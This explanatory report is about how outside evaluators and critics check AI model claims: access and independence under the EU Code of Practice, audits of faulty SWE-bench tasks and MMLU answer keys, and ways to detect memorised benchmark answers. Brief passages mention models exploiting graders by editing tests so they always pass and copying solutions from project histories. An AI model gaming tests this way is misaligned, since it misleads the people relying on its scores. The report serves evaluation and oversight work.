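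The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety chapter for the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release, and to give them adequate access, information, time and computing power. Where appropriate, this access includes activations, gradients, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.

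The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most risks and evaluation methods. Charnock and colleagues read this as a requirement for most evaluations, but a company could argue that less time was enough in its own case. A company can also skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already met the Code's conditions, or if the company started looking for qualified evaluators early and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

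The Code is about large-scale risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI, so it gives little help to someone challenging a claim about a model's ability in mathematics or software repair. It is also voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the EU law behind the Code, and the Commission was due to start enforcing the Act for these models on 2 August 2026.

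The Commission may get much deeper access than company-appointed evaluators. Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented on in April would let it inspect a model's weights and the infrastructure the model runs on, and give it every level of access the company's own employees have.

### Security, trade secrets and staff time

Developers worry that anything they share with evaluators may leak. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. More limited access can also reveal trade secrets, since researchers have used token probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. A version of a model that doesn't refuse requests would help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally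 pass know-how from one to another.

Hurel and her co-authors wrote their framework to address these worries. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published it in May 2026 with support from Google, after consulting 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation organisations and elsewhere. The framework rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of risk, such as theft of the model or tampering with it. It rates the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. Ordinary querying is among the least dangerous, though someone could still train a copy of the model on the answers. Hurel and her colleagues call the ratings indicative, and many of the incidents they cite did not involve evaluators.

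Structured access can reduce the risk. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and the evaluator works through a controlled interface that lets her fine-tune the model or read its activations without copying the weights. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer's hardware that keeps data hidden even from whoever runs the machine. The RUSI framework also recommends accounts that expire automatically and environments from which evaluators cannot export data.

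Structured access largely addresses the worry about stolen weights, and developers already run their models for customers in a similar way. Secure enclaves are less practical for now. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving methods in general need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

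All of this takes staff time, and a long test can delay a release. The paper suggests appointing one person to deal with evaluators and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate every detail. It also argues that the benefits of more access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often volunteer for outside assessments. But companies have mostly volunteered for short tests with limited access, which suggests at most that they found such tests worthwhile.

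The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can confirm a developer's results, check them with independent methods and add expertise the developer lacks. But it recommends outside assessments only "where appropriate", which in practice leaves the decision to the developer.

### Keeping the test secret

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. When an evaluator runs private questions on a developer's servers, the developer can see them. If the questions end up in the training data, even by accident, later scores on them will be a poor measure of what the model can do. The researchers Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne call this the problem of mutual privacy, because the developer also wants to keep its model private from the evaluator.

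Some measures that protect developers can expose evaluators' tests. To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers log evaluators' sessions and look for suspicious patterns in their queries, but a complete log gives the developer a copy of the test. Under the European Commission's Code, companies may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests before release without the evaluator's permission. After release, the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets companies analyse the results to assess and reduce risks, but not train on them without permission. An evaluator who plans to reuse her questions should agree on the logging rules before testing starts.

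In principle, a secure enclave could keep the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. Writing new questions for each test is simpler, but it is expensive and makes results harder to compare over time.

Government bodies also see a need for secrecy in testing. NIST has started a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Canada's innovation department, ISED, accepts in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators may withhold details that would undermine a test if published. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes. An evaluator can partly make up for this by publishing a few sample questions and letting an independent expert inspect the rest.

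### Who pays, and who can block publication

At a workshop on outside evaluation, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence criticised the standard practice in which AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this problem if she hopes the company will hire her again.

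The European Commission's Code counts evaluators as independent if they do not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and if the company does not control their conclusions. It does not specify whether a fee creates financial dependence. One fee among many probably doesn't, but an evaluator who gets most of her income from a single developer has a strong reason not to upset it. This became more pressing when six companies agreed with the White House in 2026 to hire outside auditors.

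Other sources of funding also have problems. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes charitable funding as unpredictable and too small, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but as a group they would still depend on the industry. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, and its donors included employees of leading AI companies. Critics have interests too, so a competitor that reports a model's failures should disclose its stake, just as OpenAI and Epoch should have disclosed theirs in FrontierMath from the start.

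An evaluator's financial ties matter most when readers have to rely on her judgement, for example that she tried hard enough to make a model succeed, and least when she publishes a witness, which readers can check for themselves.

A developer that controls publication can distort the record even when every evaluator is honest. If ten evaluators test a model, three find a serious problem and the developer blocks their reports, the public sees only the seven favourable ones. Developers have a legitimate reason to ask for some cuts, since a report might include instructions for getting around a safeguard. Evaluators can let the developer remove dangerous details but not change the conclusions, and state in the report what the developer removed.

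Confidentiality agreements are a common way to prevent leaks, but they can also keep evaluators from publishing. To balance these concerns, the European Commission's Code requires companies to include any available reports from outside evaluators in what they send to the EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality duties allow, and leaves evaluators in control of publishing their findings. For tests done after a model's release, a company cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days unless it has an exceptional reason, such as a risk that the findings would help attackers.

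### Testing without the developer's permission

Many challengers have no agreement with the developer. Someone who doubts that a model's safeguards work has to try to get past them, which the terms of service often forbid. The developer can then suspend her account, which ends the test, or threaten to sue.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies give a safe harbour to researchers who test in good faith. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (the legal part) or suspend their accounts (the technical part). The workshop that Stanford HAI describes also called for legal protection for outside evaluators. Some worry that criminals could pose as researchers, and the usual answer is to protect only people who follow certain rules.

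Companies that sign the European Commission's Code agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model after its release or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats, and they must follow the company's procedure for reporting vulnerabilities. The companies also agree to give evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

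But companies choose these evaluators from applicants, and the protection appears to cover only those they choose. A critic who was rejected or never applied still has to rely on the terms of service and the company's goodwill. The RUSI framework has a similar gap, because it recommends safe-harbour clauses in a contract between developer and evaluator.

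## Checking the test items and the graders

A critic who has no agreement with a developer can still check a public benchmark by downloading the tasks and comparing each task's instructions with the answers its grader accepts. This doesn't require running a model. People who did this with two widely used coding benchmarks found faults in a large share of the tasks.

### The SWE-bench audits

Each task in SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a report of a problem with it, such as a crash. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and the grader runs tests that the model never sees. The tests come from the fix that the project's own developers had already made.

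In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers reviewing each task, and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026, the best models' scores on it were rising only slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI reviewed the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

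OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 of these, the tests required some detail of the original fix. In another 26, the tests checked for things not specified in the task, and the remaining seven had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the solutions. On 23 February 2026 it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

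Scale AI had made SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The day after OpenAI's announcement, a critic posted an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with Anthropic's model Claude, and argued that Pro was much worse than Verified. Many of its tests barely checked the behavior the task required. One set of tests even required a wrong answer. It expected an "is not one of" operator to return false, rather than true, when a value was missing from a list, because the tests came from a version of the project in which the operator was broken.

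SWE-Bench Pro still came into wider use. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track models on the benchmark. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each of these several times, and a researcher who read their summaries judged 200 tasks (27.4 per cent of the benchmark) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each suspicious task, which led to a count of 249 broken tasks (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

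The makers of Pro published a repaired version in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66 per cent of the original benchmark. That is more than double OpenAI's estimate, mostly because the two teams counted different things. In 247 of the 480 tasks, the main fault was in the grading software or the environment the code ran in, often something as small as a script that ran far more tests than needed. Another 21 had miscellaneous faults. The remaining 212 make up 29 per cent of the benchmark, which is closer to OpenAI's estimate, although the two teams sorted faults differently and may not have counted the same tasks.

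OpenAI stood to gain from Pro's decline. In June the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had replaced Pro in its index of coding agents because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the switch raised OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of one of Anthropic's systems. This interest is a reason to check OpenAI's findings, but Scale AI, which stood to lose from Pro's decline, still helped to repair or discard more tasks than OpenAI had called broken.

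### Faults that lower scores and faults that raise them

A faulty task can fail a model that did the work or pass one that didn't. The SWE-bench audits turned up both.

| Fault | Example | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| The test requires a detail the task never states | A task asks the tool pylint to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task does not mention | Lowers |
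| The test covers extra work | A task describes one bug in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The tests also check the fixes for two others | Lowers |
| The instructions contradict the test | A task from the project OpenLibrary asks for one space, and the hidden test expects two | Lowers |
| The grading setup is broken | A missing component causes a test to be skipped, and the grader counts this as a failure | Lowers |
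| The test is too lenient | A task asks for a cache, which should store data and return it later. A cache that never stores or finds anything passes | Raises |
| The instructions give away the solution | A task names the exact block of code to change | Raises |

A faulty test item or grader can make a model's score too low, which weakens a claim that the model cannot do something, or too high, which weakens a claim that it can. A wrong answer key can have either effect, because a grader using it will mark correct answers wrong and accept answers that match the key's error.

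In its first audit, OpenAI called the faults in the top two rows "narrow" and "wide" tests. By July it was calling them "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts", which implies that the instructions are partly at fault. A benchmark maker can fix either the tests or the instructions. Dan and colleagues added the missing details to the instructions and never changed a test to fit them, since a weaker test would measure something else. They dropped a task if stating the missing detail would have given away the solution.

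These faults seem to be more common in some benchmarks than others, depending on how people build them. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, searched several coding benchmarks for tests that depend on names, file paths or exact messages missing from the task description. The problem affected a third or more of the tasks where the makers had used release notes or AI-written summaries as descriptions, but almost none where they had screened the tasks or written them to match their tests.

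Graders that compare text have simpler faults. *AusClinBench*, a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, marks an answer correct only if it exactly matches the key. *AusClinBench* (2026) reports that this rule rejected "the entire limb" because the key had an underscore between the words, and "2-6" because the model had typed a longer dash. When one such question was changed to multiple choice, the number of models that got it right rose from zero to 27 out of 28. Some of that increase may have come from the models seeing the options.

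On multiple-choice tests, a model may ramble instead of giving a letter, so the grader needs a rule for scoring such answers. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) compares scoring rules on identical answers. The choice of rule changed the scores of models that rambled by up to 22 points on MMAD, one of the image benchmarks in the study, but made no difference for three models that gave clean letters. An auditor can quickly test for this problem by reading a sample of the answers that the grader marked wrong.

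### What faulty tasks do to a score

Even without knowing which faulty tasks a model passed, an evaluator can work out limits on how well it did on the sound ones. Let *s* be the model's score, *f* the share of tasks that are faulty and *q* its score on the sound tasks alone. The score on the sound tasks is lowest if the model passed as many faulty tasks as possible, and highest if it passed as few as possible:

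(s − f) / (1 − f) ≤ q ≤ s / (1 − f)

where *q* also cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. Take the score of 80.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro and suppose that 30 of every 100 tasks are broken. If the model passed all 30, it solved 50.3 of the 70 sound tasks, or about 72 per cent. If it solved all 70 sound tasks, it also passed 10.3 of the 30 broken ones. So its score on the sound tasks lies between 72 and 100 per cent, and it passed at least a third of the broken tasks. OpenAI's two reviews give slightly different limits.

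| Estimate of broken tasks | Score on the sound tasks | Broken tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents and a researcher) | 73 to 100 per cent | At least 56 |
| 249 (engineers) | 70 to 100 per cent | At least 105 |

Lenient tests cannot explain all of these passes. The engineers chose leniency as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. By their count, the model therefore passed at least 36 tasks with a different main fault, such as a test that required an unstated detail. The model may have guessed the detail, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered the original fix.

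The 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified make up 16.4 per cent of its 500 tasks. If nobody could pass them honestly and the other 418 were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6 per cent, and any higher score would have to include passes on faulty tasks. A score of 80.9 per cent could mean that a model solved almost 97 per cent of the sound tasks and passed none of the faulty ones, or that it solved only 77 per cent of the sound tasks and passed all of the faulty ones.

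According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 faulty tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. If a model scored 80.9 per cent and 31 of the tasks it passed were faulty, it would have solved about 89 per cent of the sound ones.

An evaluator who has the models' patches can correct the tests and regrade the patches, which tells her more than limits do. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, did this for the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. They had an AI model loosen tests that seemed too strict, and checked that the original fix still passed and the unrepaired code still failed. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61 per cent passed. Counting these as correct would add 33 to 60 solved tasks to each submission, raising its score by up to 12 percentage points.

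Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests that had seemed fine. Of the patches that had failed those tests, 29 per cent passed the loosened versions. In most of the cases they inspected, the patch fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related one, so they treat their corrected scores as upper limits.

Lenient tests probably distort scores on Verified at least as much as overly strict ones do. Aggarwal and Hu cite the SWE-ABS project, which added stricter tests and found that about 20 per cent of the patches accepted from the top 30 submissions then failed. A system that scored 80 per cent would lose 16 points if a fifth of its passes were wrong, while the median gain from loosening the strict tests is 9 points. Both figures are rough, and the added tests may be too strict in places.

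Whether faults change the ranking of models depends mostly on how close the scores are and whether the faults affect some models more than others. Aggarwal and Hu's corrections would change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, many of which had similar scores before the corrections. Ding found that removing the affected tests left the ranking on one benchmark largely intact. The Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second-highest among the models tested on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, after researchers corrected the flawed questions.

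### Choosing which items to check

OpenAI's figure of 59.4 per cent is the share of faulty tasks among those that o3 often failed. The auditors did not look at the other 362 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the figure does not apply to the whole benchmark.

Evaluators can find faulty test items efficiently by starting with the questions that models fail. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, an AI auditor and a second reviewer rejected the answer key for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed. They rejected none of the keys for 60 questions that all twelve had answered correctly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a benchmark of questions about images, each answered by ten people. For 13 per cent of all questions, at most three of the ten people gave the official answer. Among the questions that every model failed, that share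 was 53 per cent.

An auditor who looks only at failures will find tests that are too strict but miss those that are too lenient. Suppose a model can do 70 of 100 tasks. Strict tests wrongly fail it on five of those 70, and lenient tests wrongly pass it on five of the other 30, so it scores 70, which happens to be right. An auditor who checks only the 30 failures finds the five strict tests and raises the score to 75, which makes it less accurate even though each correction was justified.

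This may partly explain why the critic who sampled Pro at random saw leniency as its most common fault, while OpenAI, whose filter looked at failed attempts among other things, found more tests that were too strict. A developer also has more reason to investigate the tasks its model fails than those it passes, while a critic who wants to lower a score is tempted to focus on the passes.

A random sample avoids the problem and is the only one of these methods that fairly estimates how common faults are. The sample needn't be large. If an auditor checks 100 random tasks and finds 30 faulty, the true share probably lies between about 22 and 40 per cent. She can then search both the failures and the passes for more faults to repair, as long as she reports these targeted searches separately from the sample.

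### When all the models disagree with the key

Auditors can also look for questions on which several models agree with one another but not with the answer key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU, an older benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They gave 5,406 questions to twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes their study, which they published on 1 December.

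The answer key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The human experts who produced MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the benchmark, had already caught 34 of the errors, and Yue and Vance found the other 29. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the other two, none of the options was fully correct.

One question was about how buying a Chinese-made entertainment system affects American net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is right because GDP counts only what a country produces. The purchase raises consumption and lowers net exports by the same amount.

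Unanimous disagreement with a key was a good sign here that the key was wrong, but it missed most of the errors. Of the 85 keys that the MMLU-Redux experts had already corrected, all twelve models disagreed with the original key on only 34.

On harder questions, agreement can be much less reliable. Let *e* be the share of keys that are wrong, *a* the chance that all the models unite on another answer when the key is wrong, and *b* the chance that they do so when the key is right. The chance that a disputed key really is wrong is then

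e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)·b)

In MMLU, *e* is at least 2 per cent and *a* is about 40 per cent. If *b* is one in a thousand, a disputed key is wrong about 89 per cent of the time. But *b* rises quickly with difficulty. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of a series of medical questions. On a very hard set, all eight agreed on 29 per cent of the questions, and 79 per cent of those unanimous answers were wrong according to the key. That makes *b* about 23 per cent, so with the same *e* and *a*, only about 3 per cent of disputed keys would be wrong. That figure would be higher if the medical test has more bad keys than MMLU.

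Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so the answers of twelve models are not twelve independent pieces of evidence. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that when two models both got a question about an image wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 26 or 27 per cent expected by chance. If all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, an expert has good reason to check the question, but the agreement does not justify changing the key.

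### Judging an item and publishing the fault

Several people should judge each item before seeing anyone else's verdict, because the first opinion tends to anchor the rest. In its July audit, OpenAI had each engineer form a view from the task, the tests and the original fix before reading the automated analysis. Each engineer then labelled the fault, rated its severity using concrete evidence, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review.

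Reviewers also need a precise question to answer. Aggarwal and Hu suggest imagining competent developers who know the project and have read the task, but have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. Would every correct fix they wrote pass the tests? If not, the tests are too strict. For multiple-choice questions, reviewers in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, first check whether the question and options are clear, then whether the answer key is correct.

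Auditors should expect some of their own suspicions to be wrong. In *From Small to Large*, a second reviewer argued for the published answer key whenever the first auditor questioned it, and 125 of 136 objections held up. Dan and colleagues used 23 engineers, who had to cite the file and line that supported each alleged fault. In their main round of review, the engineers rejected the allegations against 45 of the 200 tasks, most often because the task did not give away the solution as alleged.

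Human labels need checking too. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes typical mistakes by people who label coding tasks, such as rating a task's tests as adequate when the tests require an exact error message that the task never mentions.

Repairs can also go wrong, and Dan and colleagues had a good way to catch this. After one engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, tried to solve it from the new text. The team kept the repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests. Of 18 tasks that every model setup had failed before such a repair, the leading systems now all solve 15.

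Finally, the auditor should publish each fault with an example that demonstrates it. For a test that is too lenient, a wrong patch that passes is enough, and anyone can run it. Showing that a test is too strict is harder, as Aggarwal and Hu point out, because a patch that fails may be wrong. But an auditor can come close to proof when the test depends on a name the task doesn't state. Ding withheld a single hidden name from reference solutions, and in 126 of 128 cases the tests would no longer compile. Similarly, if the auditor renames a function throughout the original fix, the program works exactly as before but the test fails. Readers then only have to judge whether the task gave any hint of the name.

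OpenAI published its overall findings on both benchmarks and described some of the faulty tasks, but did not release its verdict on each task. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises this and argues for "no leaderboard without an audit trail", meaning that every published score should come with audit results and a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark. The criticism is fair, because without the full list of verdicts nobody can recompute a model's score on the sound tasks or dispute OpenAI's verdict on a particular task. Yue and Vance released their data and code, so an economist who thinks the old answer key was right about GDP can use them to argue for it.

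### AI models as auditors

Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on their review, which is more time than most critics have. AI models can read every task in a benchmark in far less time, and by late 2026 there was some evidence of how accurate their reviews are.

Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for tests that were too strict, and counted a task as faulty only if both models flagged it. On tasks set aside to check the method, the pair caught 89 per cent of those that human auditors had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of those known to be fine. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18 per cent. The pair flagged 23 per cent of all tasks in Verified and 35 per cent of those in Pro. The figure for Pro is less certain because they had no Pro tasks that they knew to be fine. They also tested the method only on clear cases, so its error rate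 on borderline tasks could be much higher.

Models seem weaker at spotting lenient tests. In OpenAI's July audit, the engineers chose leniency as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agents in only 4.1 per cent. To find lenient tests, an auditor can ask a model to write plausible but wrong solutions and see which pass, as SWE-ABS does. Having models attempt the tasks as well as read them helps mainly with finding tests that are too strict. When Dan and colleagues ran strong agents on every task and had a model examine the failures, they found 39 suspect tasks that an earlier review of the written materials had missed.

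An AI auditor may also make the same mistakes as the models under test, especially if it comes from the same developer. If Claude fails a question and another version of Claude then says the answer key is wrong, that is weak evidence of an error in the key. The auditor should come from a different developer where possible and should not see the models' answers. In the medical study, the auditor chose its own answer to each question before it judged the key, and did not know which questions the models had missed. Even so, the researchers describe the audit as model-based and released the disputed questions for doctors to review.

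An AI auditor's reported accuracy can be misleading. Aggarwal and Hu cite Task Verification Bench, which compares auditors' reports with defects that benchmark makers have acknowledged. Giving an auditor credit for every faulty task it flags, whatever reason it gives, can overstate the share of defects it catches by up to 54 percentage points. For example, the auditor might complain about an ambiguous sentence when the task's actual fault is a test that accepts anything. Evaluators should check that the faults an auditor describes are real before relying on it.

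## Finding out whether answers were memorised or looked up

Even when every task is sound and every grader works, a model can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. It may have seen the answers in training, which evaluators call contamination, or found them online during the test. It may also have exploited the grader, for example by editing its tests so that they always pass.

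A model that saw an answer might have solved the task anyway, so proving that it saw the answer does not show how much its score rose. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect by controlling what models saw. Singh wrote 2,048 new four-option tasks, each with a right answer that depended on a private fact nobody could work out from the task. Singh then trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the facts for a different half of the tasks. Copies that had seen the relevant fact scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher than copies that had not. The gain depends on how Singh trained the models, so it cannot be used to correct scores on real benchmarks. It also varied threefold between two models on the same database tasks, which suggests that no single correction would work.

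Some methods of detection look for exposure, and others estimate its effect on the score.

| Method | What it needs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reproduce items | Ordinary access | The model saw a particular item | A failure to reproduce an item proves little |
| Statistical tests for exposure | Usually token probabilities and similar, unseen items | The model probably saw part of the benchmark | Unreliable on sets as small as most benchmarks |
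| Fresh items of matched difficulty | People to write and check them | How far the score depends on the old items | The new items may be easier or harder |
| Items from before and after the training cutoff | Dated items and a known cutoff | Scores fall on items the model cannot have seen | Newer items may be harder |
| Changing surface details | Tasks that stay the same when the wording or names change | The model relied on familiar details | Familiarity with a subject also helps |
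| Reading transcripts | Full logs of the runs | The model looked up an answer or tampered with the grader | Misses answers recalled from training |

### Asking a model to reproduce the test

A simple check is to give a model the start of a test question and see whether it can supply the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models part of each problem, such as the first 60 per cent, and measured how closely they reproduced the remainder. It also measured how often they gave the right answer from the partial question.

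OpenAI ran a more elaborate probe for its February 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified. It had become suspicious after GPT-5.2 solved 31 almost impossible tasks. One of them came from Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a remark that Django had perhaps added this parameter around version 4.1. That information was in Django's release notes, which a programmer fixing the fault at the time could not have read.

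OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, original fix and tests. It had 15 turns per task to draw out what the model had memorised, and could change its approach after each answer. It could also write the opening words of the model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 could have given away the answers, another judge checked the strong cases for this. OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

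All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, along with the four lines of code that the fix had changed. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

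These examples are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, since a model is very unlikely to guess someone else's comment word for word. But OpenAI did not publish how many tasks showed strong contamination, and recall of some tasks does not show how many points of a score are due to memory. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing what the tests required, and memory may have helped it on other tasks too, so memory could account for more or less than 6.2 points of its score. The probe alone cannot establish OpenAI's broader conclusion that rising scores on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much of it models had seen in training.

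Weaker kinds of recall are harder to interpret. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts reveal SWE-bench Verified tasks to models a little at a time and watch for the models to mention details not yet revealed. They reported signs of a leak on more than 65 per cent of tasks for each model, but some of these signs were only the names of affected files or functions. On at least 18 per cent of tasks, the model recalled parts of the fix or the tests. A model that knows a project well can often guess which file contains a fault. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites earlier research in which models named the right file up to 76 per cent of the time on SWE-bench and still did so up to 53 per cent of the time on material from outside it.

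### Statistical tests for exposure

A model may have learned from a test question without being able to recite it. Statistical tests therefore measure small differences in how the model processes seen and unseen text, and add them up over a whole dataset. One method, CoDeC, puts other items from the same dataset before a question. These items usually help a model predict the text of an unfamiliar question, because it picks up their style, but they help less, or even make the prediction worse, if the model has memorised the question.

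Such tests work well under favourable conditions and poorly on real benchmarks. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models and got the right result in only 201 of 335 cases. One method needs a comparison set that closely resembles the benchmark and that the model has certainly never seen. When the two sets differed in style, this method wrongly indicated that the model had seen the benchmark. Another needs more data than a typical benchmark contains. CoDeC's results did not show whether a model had trained on a benchmark's test questions or only on its practice questions, which developers may legitimately use.

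Most of these methods also need token probabilities, which developers of closed models increasingly withhold. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea behind CoDeC to use only a model's visible output. On 11 open models with known training data, a dataset the model had seen scored higher than an unseen one about 95 per cent of the time. The method failed on closed models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text, and the results for three Chinese models did not clearly separate older datasets from ones published in 2026. The method also requires the evaluator to write the start of the model's reply, which some companies no longer allow on newer models.

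If a test finds nothing, the benchmark may be clean or the test may be too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of exposed items, α, that a test would detect 80 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm:

α ≈ 2.5 / (e√m)

Here *m* is the number of items, and *e*, which measures how well the detector separates seen from unseen items, is the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores for unseen items. With 500 items and an *e* of 0.5, α is about 22 per cent. A developer could run this test, truthfully report no evidence of contamination, and still have trained on a fifth of the benchmark. Shihab and colleagues found that the formula is unreliable for small samples, so evaluators should check a detector's power by simulation before relying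 on it.

The most direct evidence is in the training data, which usually only the developer can search. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data is a better basis for trusting a benchmark than any test they tried.

### Estimating how much memory adds

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report published with the model), Anthropic said it had searched the model's training data for CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from research papers, and found most of the questions and answers. Anthropic then altered 100 questions or images so that the right answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, a Google model and an OpenAI model all scored higher on the altered versions than on the originals.

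This suggests that memory added little to the score, even though the exposure was extensive. But that assumes the altered questions are as hard as the originals, and Anthropic claims only that their difficulty is approximately equal. If the altered questions were easier, that could have hidden a benefit from memory. For another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, Anthropic found many of the images in its training data but could not write enough equivalent questions, so it left the score out of the system card.

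The best-known attempt to match difficulty dates from 2024. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, in the style of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. They checked the match in several ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 20 per cent.
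- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
- Two models that predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which points to memorisation, though the relationship was only moderate. Even models with a clear drop had some real ability. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 per cent lower but still solved more than half of the new problems. A critic could fairly have said that its GSM8K score was too high, but not that it couldn't do the mathematics.

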